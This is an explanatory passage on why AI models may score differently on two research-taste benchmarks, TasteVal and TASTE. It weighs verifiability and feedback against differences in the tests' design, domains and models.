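Verifiability is a plausible explanation for the difference. In *TasteVal*, a bad experiment produces disappointing results and the model can change course. Developers could also reward a model for success on similar tasks during training. In *TASTE*, the model makes one judgement and gets no feedback, and a rule can't readily score the quality of a proposal. The October mathematics release shows a similar contrast. The model produced proofs that a computer could check, but it was less good at explaining them. OpenAI promised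 to improve the citations and exposition in future papers, and later described its manuscripts as "raw research data".

However, the two tests also cover different kinds of research and involve different models. *TasteVal* measures results, whereas *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who often disagree among themselves, so a model could lose points on *TASTE* for preferring a proposal that would have turned out better. A model may also be good at improving a project through repeated experiments but poor at choosing one from a written description, even if its training rewarded both. Verifiability could therefore matter by providing a reward during training or feedback while the model works, and these tests can't separate the two effects.
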